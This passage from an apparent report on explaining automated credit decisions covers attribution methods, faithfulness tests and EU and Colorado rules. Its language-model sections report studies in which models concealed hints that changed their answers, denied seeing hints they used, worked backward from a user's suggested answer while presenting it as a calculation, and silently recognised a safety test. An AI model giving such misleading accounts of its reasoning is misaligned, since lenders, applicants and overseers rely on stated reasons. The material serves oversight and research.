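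A counterfactual is useful as advice only if the person can act on it. The loan applicant owes 4,500 on a card with a limit of 5,000, so reducing the balance to 20% of the limit means repaying 3,500. Someone who needs a loan may not have that much. Lenders can exclude factors that applicants can't change and offer several alternatives, as Wachter and colleagues suggest. Their method also treats factors as independent, although changing one often changes another. For example, a new job might raise someone's income but reset their time in the job to zero.

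Advice can also go out of date. If the applicant cuts their card use to 20% but the lender has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 560, the lender will refuse them again. A lender that gives this kind of advice should therefore leave a margin above the pass mark or say how long it will honour the advice. The applicant may also need to change less as time passes, because after ten more months in the same job, card use of 26% would be enough.

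A counterfactual can be useful even when nobody can make the change it describes. If removing one missed payment would have changed the result, the applicant knows that entry is worth checking.

### How often explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies, and 21 said they had often seen different methods give different reasons for the same prediction. The interviewees expected methods to give the same top factors, in the same order and with the same signs, but not the same numbers, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other.

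Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They also showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The samples were small and the study is several years old, but later research has found more sources of disagreement.

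One source of differing explanations is the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In such cases, the applicant would receive the same decision from either model but different reasons, and each explanation may be faithful to its own model.

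Retraining can have the same effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when factors are strongly related, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its example is a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Training it twice on the same data, with different random starting points, can produce two equally good models in which the order of importance of these factors is reversed. A ranking that is faithful to each model therefore changes with retraining, and one that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or treat the factors as tied, which makes it incomplete.

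Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging attributions over at least 25 separately trained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it meant reporting closely related factors as tied. Their main results concern a factor's overall importance to a model, so they do not show how often one applicant's main reason would change.

### What attributions can't tell an applicant

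A negative attribution for card use does not necessarily mean that using the card less would help, though many people would read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, no rule that relies only on attributions from certain methods is guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether raising or lowering a factor would help. The theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference from the baseline and treat factors separately when the model does. These include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the case.

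An attribution measured against a distant baseline doesn't show whether a small change from where an applicant is now would help them. Imagine two models whose only input is card use. In both, an applicant at 90% scores 75 points less than someone at the 40% baseline, so the attribution is −75. In the first model, the score falls steadily as card use rises. In the second, it is lowest at 80% and recovers slightly by 90%. Cutting card use from 90% to 80% would therefore raise the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second, even though the attribution is the same in both.

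The theorem is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting which direction of change in an input would raise the output. LIME and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but not on images.

Despite these results, the −75 is still a correct share of the score gap, and for a linear model such as the lender's formula it also points in the right direction. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, which a lender can do in seconds. The lender can also build in a *monotonic constraint*, which prevents the score from rising when card use rises. Ramachandram and colleagues suggest such constraints for financial risk scoring, and they would rule out the model with the dip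 at 80%.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Analysts usually test an attribution by changing the factors it names and watching the output. Suppose a refusal letter gives card use and missed payments as the reasons. The analyst replaces both with the average applicant's values and leaves the job history alone. The score rises from 445 to 580, so the applicant would have passed with average values for these two factors. The analyst then keeps the applicant's own card use and missed payments but substitutes the average job history. The score is 485, so these two factors are enough for a refusal by themselves.

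A letter that named only job history would fail both tests. If the applicant's job history were average, they would still score 485 and be refused. If their job history stayed the same and everything else were average, they would score 580 and pass.

The two tests can also contradict each other. Suppose a lender deducts 200 points from anyone with a past bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant has both. Removing the bankruptcy changes nothing, because the court judgment still triggers the deduction, so the removal test gives the bankruptcy no importance. But the bankruptcy alone would also trigger the deduction, so the retention test gives it full importance.

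Shanklin and colleagues examined eight such measures and proved that three of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three are versions of the removal and retention tests, and the third checks whether the attributions correctly predict how far the score moves when the inputs change. They conclude that these measures test different claims, so an auditor first has to decide what the explanation is supposed to mean. For example, "these factors caused your refusal" needs a different test from "changing these factors would have got you the loan".

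Every test that removes a factor must put something in its place, so the tester again has to choose a baseline. A careless replacement can produce a record that no applicant could have. For example, card balance, limit and percentage used depend on one another, so changing only the percentage makes the three inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing all three together. Testing is still worthwhile, because people can design models and explanations so that the stated reasons look harmless and hide what really determines the output.

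### Should lenders use only readable models?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. A separate explanation of a complex model has to simplify it, so it will sometimes be wrong about what the model did. A readable model avoids this problem because it needs no separate explanation, and staff can spot a mistaken weight before it affects anyone. Ramachandram and colleagues also prefer readable models and want regulation to encourage their use. They warn that explanations added later can give people unwarranted confidence in an opaque system.

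The usual objection to readable models is that they can be less accurate. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a conventional scorecard gives using 85% of a card's limit the same value whether the person has a clean fifteen-year credit history or a two-year history with recent late payments. A more complex model can treat the two cases differently. If their risk does differ, the scorecard will refuse some people who would have repaid and lend to others who can't, so lower accuracy can hurt applicants as well as the lender.

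For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, who saw accuracy and legal compliance as preconditions. To them, an inaccurate system was a liability however transparent it was. But a readable model may be only slightly less accurate. Evite and colleagues cite a finance study in which some readable models performed very well, with relatively little loss of accuracy. A lender can measure the difference by building a readable model and an opaque one, then comparing them on past loans that were not used to build either. If the difference is negligible, the opaque model is hard to justify.

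A readable model still leaves some choices open. Caraker and colleagues show that Lasso, a common way of fitting a linear formula with few factors, can put all the weight on one of two closely related factors and none on the other. Which factor gets the weight may depend on chance variation in the training data. The invented lender's formula is completely readable, but the main reason for its refusal is still card use when measured against one baseline and time in the job when measured against another. The lender has to choose a baseline and be able to defend it, whichever kind of model it uses.

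## Do a language model's stated reasons show how it decided?

Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model. The model reads the application, including the credit report and a letter from the applicant, and writes "approve" or "refuse". If the lender asks for a reason, the model writes a fluent one: "The applicant uses 90% of their card limit, which suggests financial strain." The lender could paste that sentence into the refusal letter without choosing a baseline or calculating attributions. But the sentence is more output from the same model, and it may not describe how the model arrived at "refuse". In experiments, models' stated reasons often leave out something that changed their answer.

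### Reasoning, justification and computation

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token is a word or part of a word. To produce each token, the model runs all the text so far through layers of arithmetic. This arithmetic is the *computation*, and a faithful explanation has to match it.

*Chain of thought* is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a lot of it. This text becomes part of the input for every later token, so it can affect the answer.

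An *after-the-fact justification* is a reason the model writes after its answer. If the model has already written "refuse", the reason that follows can't have influenced the decision. The reason may still be correct, because the same facts in the application could lead to both the refusal and the reason. But the model may instead be writing the kind of reason people usually give for refusing a loan. A lender that asks the model for a "decision" field followed by a "reason" field will get an after-the-fact justification. If the lender reverses the fields, the reason can affect the decision, but it still may not be faithful.

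### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons without understanding its computation. They add something to the prompt that may influence the answer, then check whether the stated reasons mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to their prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

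In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models. They put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not show that an explanation was complete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway.

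Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Several were released in late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence. Models switched 10,276 times in response to the five hints that added text to the question.

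Young then used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, any telltale wording, such as "the professor believes", counted as acknowledgement, and a panel of three AI models judged unclear cases.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to wording and panel |
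|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All five** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

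Both columns describe the same responses. The gap for the professor is probably so large because a model can mention the professor's opinion, work through the problem and then present the professor's answer as its own conclusion. Its reasoning then contains the matching words without showing that the opinion made a difference. Some of the 10,276 cases may also be due to chance, because a model's answer can vary between runs and Young ran each question only once without a hint.

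Much of the large increase from the 2025 results to Young's 69.7% may come from the test. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests this happened because the new hints were more explicit, the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

In Young's study, the rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. A lender therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another. Models were more than twice as likely to acknowledge the leaked answer key as they were to acknowledge an answer they had supposedly given earlier. The influences that would worry a lender most, such as an applicant's name or the confident tone of their letter, are arguably more like the hints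 that models tended not to mention.

### What reaches the final answer

The lender would probably take its reason from the model's final answer, where hints appeared much less often than in the reasoning. Young used a rough keyword count and found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared only in the reasoning, in 0.5% only in the final answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither.

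Young interprets the gap as models suppressing something they had recognised. A simpler possibility is that the models left the hint out of their short replies because the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them. In either case, a lender that stores only the final answer may lose the best evidence of what affected that answer, so the trace should include the model's reasoning if the model provides it.

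### Following the computation through an addition

Planted hints reveal only the influences that researchers already know about. To find others, researchers have to look inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of the internal steps between one prompt and one output. For the prompt "36+59=", the method works as follows:

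1. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original but uses *features* in place of its neurons. There are 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9.
2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. Because the imitation is imperfect, they add *error nodes*, which contain whatever difference remains between the two models. Nobody can interpret these nodes.
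3. Starting from the output "95", they work backwards and calculate how strongly each feature contributed to the other features and to the output.
4. They remove the weak connections, then group and label similar features by hand.
5. They suppress or swap a group of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The graph shows two parallel routes. One makes a rough estimate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5, and together the two routes produce 95. The last-digit feature was also active in other kinds of text, including a journal citation where it helped to predict the year 1995. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

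The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but it doesn't match the two routes in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add through one process and learned to describe addition separately, by imitating explanations in its training data. The reply is a good justification for 95, in Miller's sense, but not a faithful explanation. A language model trained on many refusal letters could likewise give a standard reason for refusing a loan, whether or not it used that reason to decide.

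A model can also work backward from a suggested answer while writing its reasoning as if it had worked forward. In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but according to the graph, it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. When the problem used the square root of 64 instead, the model got 8 whatever the user suggested.

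A stated reason can also be broadly right. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and had the model choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph also showed preeclampsia features contributing to the choice. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. This was a textbook case, though. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain and confidently explained why, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it had reasoned that way.

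### How much of the computation the graphs cover

In 2025, attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also left out how the model directs its *attention*, which moves information from one part of a text to another, so the cosine graph could not show why the model had picked up the user's 4. In July 2025, Anthropic's research site, Transformer Circuits Thread, published an extension that covers attention.

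More recent papers measure coverage with a *replacement score*, the share of influence from prompt to output that passes only through features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a score of about 0.8 for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reached 0.617 on average over 100 prompts, the best result of the four designs it compared. The other 38% of the influence passes through at least one error node, which nobody can interpret. The two papers' scores are not directly comparable, partly because the score depends on how many features can be active at once. Nor can they be compared with the earlier "quarter of prompts", because a high score doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the graph.

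The part that people have interpreted may be smaller still. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes research on how a very small language model matches verbs to their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's behaviour on this task, but the researchers interpreted smaller sets, which scored only 0.21 on a scale where 1 means reproducing the full behaviour.

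Anthropic's team has turned away from complete explanations of this kind, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire are more hopeful. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), they found that people can describe individual neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. If this holds for large models, researchers may be able to study a model's own neurons instead of an imperfect replacement. For now, a lender can't rely on attribution graphs to give a usable answer for each refusal.

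### When the answer depends on the written steps

Written reasoning is more likely to be informative when a model can't solve a problem without it. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so their working on paper is part of how they get the answer, and the same should be true of a model that needs to write out its intermediate results. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can be very useful to a reader even if it does not match the computation perfectly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. People's explanations are selective too, and a refusal letter that gives two true reasons but omits others is incomplete rather than false.

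To test whether a model needs its written steps, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, they concluded that the model had probably not relied on the reasoning. By this measure, faithfulness increased with model size up to 13 billion parameters (weights) and then declined. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points to a problem with this measure. A model that can answer a question without written steps will keep its answer when someone corrupts them, so the test may partly measure ability.

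*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied a similar test to individual steps in 16 models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but 24% were on the sixth, a set of medical questions. A loan application is probably more like a medical judgement than a long calculation, because a capable model can assess it as a whole without writing anything down. If so, the lender has less reason to trust the written steps.

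The newest models may also need to write out their reasoning less often. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less informative to an outside reader than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A lender that upgrades its model could therefore get better decisions but less informative reasoning.

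### Can models report on their own workings?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025 on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. Earlier research by Kadavath and colleagues, which Young cites, found that models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. But the addition example shows that a model can lack access to the process behind a particular answer, even a very simple one. A lender therefore can't use evidence that models sometimes introspect to determine whether the stated reason for a particular refusal is correct.

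Another approach is to train a separate model to describe the internal states. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains one copy of a language model to turn internal numbers into a written description, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the descriptions showed signs that Claude had recognised the situation as a test, although it never wrote this.

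These descriptions can also be wrong. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in a text that did not contain it. Invented reasons are much harder to check than invented quotations, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes a lot of computation because it produces hundreds of tokens for each set of numbers. It may help specialists investigate a model, but it is not reliable enough to supply the reason in a refusal letter.

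### Checking a reason before it goes in a letter

The lender can check the model's stated reason with the removal test used for attributions, changing only the factor the model named. Because a language model's answer can vary even when the input is the same, the lender has to run the original and changed inputs several times each.

Suppose the model says it refused the applicant because of heavy card use. The lender runs four versions of the application 20 times each:

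| Version of the application | Refusals out of 20 |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 19 |
| Card use reduced from 90% to 20% | 18 |
| Both missed payments removed | 4 |
| Different name | 19 |

In this invented result, card use made almost no difference, so the lender should not give it as the reason. The missed payments did matter, even though the model's stated reasons left them out. The lender could name them in the letter after checking that the payments were late.

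For this test, the lender has to change the factor everywhere it appears, including the card balance and any mention in the applicant's letter. Each run should start from the application alone, without the model's earlier refusal, because Young's experiment shows that a supposed earlier answer can influence the next one. The model version, instructions and settings must also match those behind the original decision, so the lender should run the test before sending its letter to the applicant, while that version is still available.

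Some reasons are too vague to test. If the model writes that the application "lacks a convincing financial profile", the lender doesn't know what to change in the application to test that reason. The lender should ask the model for specific facts or leave the reason out.

A reason that passes the test did affect the decision, but it may not be the only reason or the most important one. A reason that mattered can also fail the test when another factor would have been enough for a refusal by itself, as with the bankruptcy and the court judgment. The lender should therefore also try changing factors together.

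The lender should also test factors that the model has not named, especially those it must not use. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) did this for hiring, using pairs of résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name. The size and direction of racial bias depended on the model, its training date and the wording of the prompt. The lender would therefore have to repeat the test after changing its model or instructions. It would also need to test many applications, because a small bias could easily go unnoticed in 20 runs of one case.

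The lender can avoid much of this work by giving the language model a smaller task. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into computer code, and running the code produces the answer. The lender could likewise use the language model only to find the job start date, missed payments and card balance in the documents, then let the original formula calculate the score. The reasons would come from the formula, and staff could check each extracted fact against its source.

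## What must developers give the staff who run and oversee a system?

A lender must be able to rerun a model to test a stated reason for a decision, and it needs the formula to recalculate a score by hand. A lender that buys its scoring software may be unable to do either. Its loan officers, engineers and internal auditors then depend on what the software company gives them. The EU AI Act and a new Colorado law both set minimum requirements for what the company must provide, but neither entitles a lender to everything the company knows.

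### When the EU duties start

The EU duties apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness and ranking job applicants. Software that advises doctors can also be high-risk because it falls under the medical devices law, one of the product laws listed in Annex I.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the Annex III duties would have begun. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, late technical standards and a lack of guidance contributed to the delay.

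Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type of system, including copies sold later. If a software company sells a scoring product to one lender in November 2027, it can sell the unchanged product to other lenders in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires systems intended for public bodies to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

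The exemption gives developers a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid changing them. That may be hard in lending, where analysts refit models as borrowers' behaviour changes. Whether a refitted model stays exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat refitting as a significant change in design.

### Who receives what

| Article | Material | Who receives it | What it covers |
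|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Technical documentation | Regulators and, for some systems, independent assessors | Design choices, training data, test results |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Whoever controls them, developer or deployer | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system |
| 13 | Instructions for use | The deployer | Purpose, accuracy, limits, required inputs, meaning of outputs |
| 14 | Oversight measures | The people who oversee the system for the deployer | How to interpret, override and stop the system |
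| 19 and 26 | Stored logs | Developer and deployer each keep those they control | At least six months of records |

The technical documentation is the most detailed of these. It must describe the system's general logic, the reasons for the main design choices, what the system optimises for and how much its parameters matter. An auditor who wanted to know why a missed payment deducts 40 points would look there first. But Article 11 does not require the developer to show this file to the deployer. Developers of credit-scoring systems also assess their own compliance, so it might be that nobody outside the company reads the file until a regulator asks for it. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that several EU countries have not yet appointed the authorities that would ask.

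Small companies can use a simplified form of the documentation. The Omnibus extends this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover of up to €150 million, which could include many specialist suppliers of scoring software.

The deployer receives the instructions for use, which must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The invented lender's instructions might state that 30% of past borrowers with scores near 445 defaulted, that the score is less accurate for people with short credit histories, and that the card balance should be less than a month old. A loan officer could use this information without knowing why this applicant scored 445.

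Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret" its output, but doesn't specify whether this means knowing what a score of 445 predicts or knowing which facts produced it. The instructions must describe any technical features that help to explain outputs, but only "where applicable". A developer could argue that a product without such features has nothing to describe, and a regulator could reply that nobody can interpret a refusal without knowing what led to it. Until regulators or courts settle this, a deployer that needs reasons for individual cases should ask for them in its contract.

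### What the person overseeing the system must be able to do

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The developer can build the necessary measures into the product or specify what the deployer has to do.

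Under Article 26, the deployer must then choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them in the role. In the loan example, the software company might supply an override button and a screen showing the points for each factor. The lender would have to give its officer the time and permission to use them. The officer who confirmed the refusal within about a minute may not have had a realistic chance to use an override button, even if there was one.

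The Act does not say how a developer should make an officer aware of automation bias, or how anyone would check whether the effort worked. A lenient regulator might accept a warning buried in the instructions. The deployer can learn more from its own logs, such as how long officers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the score.

The Omnibus weakened a related duty on staff training. Developers and deployers of any AI system originally had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to support its development, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The separate requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems will still apply from December 2027.

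### How long to keep the logs

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 12 of the Act requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that let the developer and deployer monitor the system. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, and not for systems that assess loan applications. The biometric logs must show when each use took place, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

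Developers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Banks keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. Six months is too short for an applicant who discovers a mistake a year later.

If the scoring software runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may control most of the logs. Article 19 requires the supplier to keep them but does not itself entitle the lender to a copy. The instructions must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs, but those instructions help only if the product lets deployers export them.

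Developers also have no finished European standard to follow for logging, transparency and human oversight. Following a standard creates a presumption that a developer meets the legal requirements it covers, but only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. CEN's prEN 18229-1 is meant to provide that presumption, but it and the international logging standard behind it are still drafts. A company designing its logs now therefore risks having to change them before the December 2027 deadline.

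### Colorado's duties begin in January 2027

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months before the first of the postponed EU duties. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, if that output materially influences an important decision about someone, such as one on lending, employment, housing, insurance or healthcare. The technology does not have to learn from data, so the invented lender's formula would probably count even if an analyst had chosen its weights by judgement. The EU Act, by contrast, excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

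The law also applies to organisations of any size, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out, and to nonprofits. A bank that builds a model solely for its own use is a deployer but not a developer in Colorado, though it would be both under the EU Act.

Colorado requires developers to give deployers:

- a general statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
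- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations, including when not to use it;
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review where applicable;
- any other information deployers reasonably need for the notices they must send to consumers.

This list does not expressly include accuracy figures, which the EU instructions must contain. But Colorado ties the developer's duty to the deployer's notices, so a developer has to consider what the deployer will need to tell people. Developers must also notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time, and keep version identifiers, change logs and copies of those notices for at least three years. Deployers must keep their own compliance records for at least three years after each decision.

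Human review requires a reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind the output. An officer who sees only "445, refuse" for the refused loan would not meet this standard.

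The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, filed in August 2026, state that developers "should" include instructions, "as appropriate", for finding the reasoning and primary factors behind a specific output. The same rule uses "must" for other requirements, such as listing the types of decision for which a system is unsuitable. A developer could reasonably conclude that the instructions for finding primary factors are not mandatory.

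The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October, so the August wording may change. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January, the day the law takes effect.

### Building on someone else's language model

Suppose a software company builds a loan-assessment product on another company's language model and sells it to the lender. The August draft calls the software company a *midstream developer*, meaning a business that builds someone else's decision technology into its own product and supplies that product to others. If its customers configure the product further before using it, the midstream developer must take reasonable steps to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass all of it on. The draft's example is a company that sells an application built on third-party language models to customers who add their own data.

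However, the documentation may not exist. Colorado's documentation duties apply only when a developer has marketed, configured, contracted or otherwise supplied its technology for use in important decisions. A company does not count as a developer if its component ends up in such a product without its actual knowledge. The law also excludes some conversational technology if nobody intends it for important decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. A language-model company may therefore owe the midstream developer no documentation. The draft's example also requires documentation only "to the extent possible".

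EU law has a similar gap. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its developer and takes on the documentation duties. The original developer must normally cooperate and share necessary information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. However, separate EU rules require developers of general-purpose models to inform companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

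Even complete documentation about a language model would not explain why a lender using it refused a particular applicant. The lender would still need to run its own tests on the same version of the model, which the model's developer may have withdrawn or changed.

### What if the supplier won't explain?

The August draft rules put much of the legal risk on the deployer. Under the Colorado law, a deployer must tell people it refuses which system it used and where their data came from, but only as far as the developer supplies this information. That exception does not cover its separate duty to describe the system's role in the decision. Under the draft rules, a deployer fails this duty if it cannot explain how the system influenced the decision, or cannot accurately give the principal reasons. So a lender could break the rules because the developer had not told it enough.

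ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* reports that the law divides fault according to each party's share, and that a developer is liable only when the deployer used its product as intended. Contracts can't shift liability for a party's own part in unlawful discrimination, but this rule doesn't obviously help a lender whose only failure was being unable to explain a refusal. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reports that the attorney general's department asked for comments on who should be responsible when an organisation relies on a vendor's AI.

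A lender doesn't necessarily need to see inside the model. Suppose the supplier keeps the formula secret and returns only a score. The inputs 10, 2 and 90 and the score 445 don't show the lender which inputs mattered. But if the lender can submit test cases, it can find out that cutting card use to 20% would have led to approval.

However, test access can reveal a simple formula. This one contains four unknown numbers: the starting score and three weights. Entering zero for every factor returns 650. Raising one factor at a time from zero to one returns 651 for time in the job, 610 for missed payments and 648.5 for card use. These four queries give the lender the whole formula. A large model would be much harder to copy, but a supplier of simple scorecards has a reason to restrict testing.

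The supplier could instead return attributions with each score and state the baseline it used. The lender would then have reasons to give, but could not check whether they were faithful. It would be better for the supplier to let the lender run tests on real disputed cases, under a confidentiality agreement and with a limit on the number of queries. The lender should settle this and access to logs and old versions before it buys the product, because it will have little bargaining power after the first complaint.

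### Objections about cost and trade secrets

Business groups have objected to the Colorado rules at every stage. In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the August draft amounted to an "explainability mandate". Crenshaw argued that the rules would effectively ban any system that can't be reverse-engineered to explain individual decisions, even where trade-secret protections should apply.

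This objection overstates the technical problem, because a lender can often find reasons by testing the model from outside. But it is partly right, since the draft requires *accurate* principal reasons and reasonable methods can disagree about the main one.

The law offers some protection for trade secrets. Human reviewers need to know the principal factors, but developers don't have to disclose source code or model weights. Under the August draft, a developer that withholds information must give its legal authority for doing so. If the reason is a trade secret, it must still provide enough information without revealing the secret. For example, a developer could disclose that card use was the main reason without disclosing its weight of 1.5.

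How fully deployers must identify their data sources is also in dispute. Crenshaw argued in September that many deployers don't know all the sources behind a third-party system. Crenshaw (2026) later objected that the October draft relies on deployers knowing where their vendors get personal data, including the sources used by data brokers further up the chain. The Chamber wants deployers to name only categories of sources, or at least to answer only for their direct suppliers. That would be cheaper, but an applicant who is told only that a false record came from "public records" can't easily correct it.

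Crenshaw complained that the department had published no quantitative estimate of the costs, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The Chamber also warned that small businesses might abandon AI tools or leave Colorado. It gave no cost figures to support this, but the concern is plausible for small lenders, which have the same duties as large banks but less influence over suppliers. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, technology and banking groups also asked for more time at the October hearing and raised possible conflicts with existing laws.

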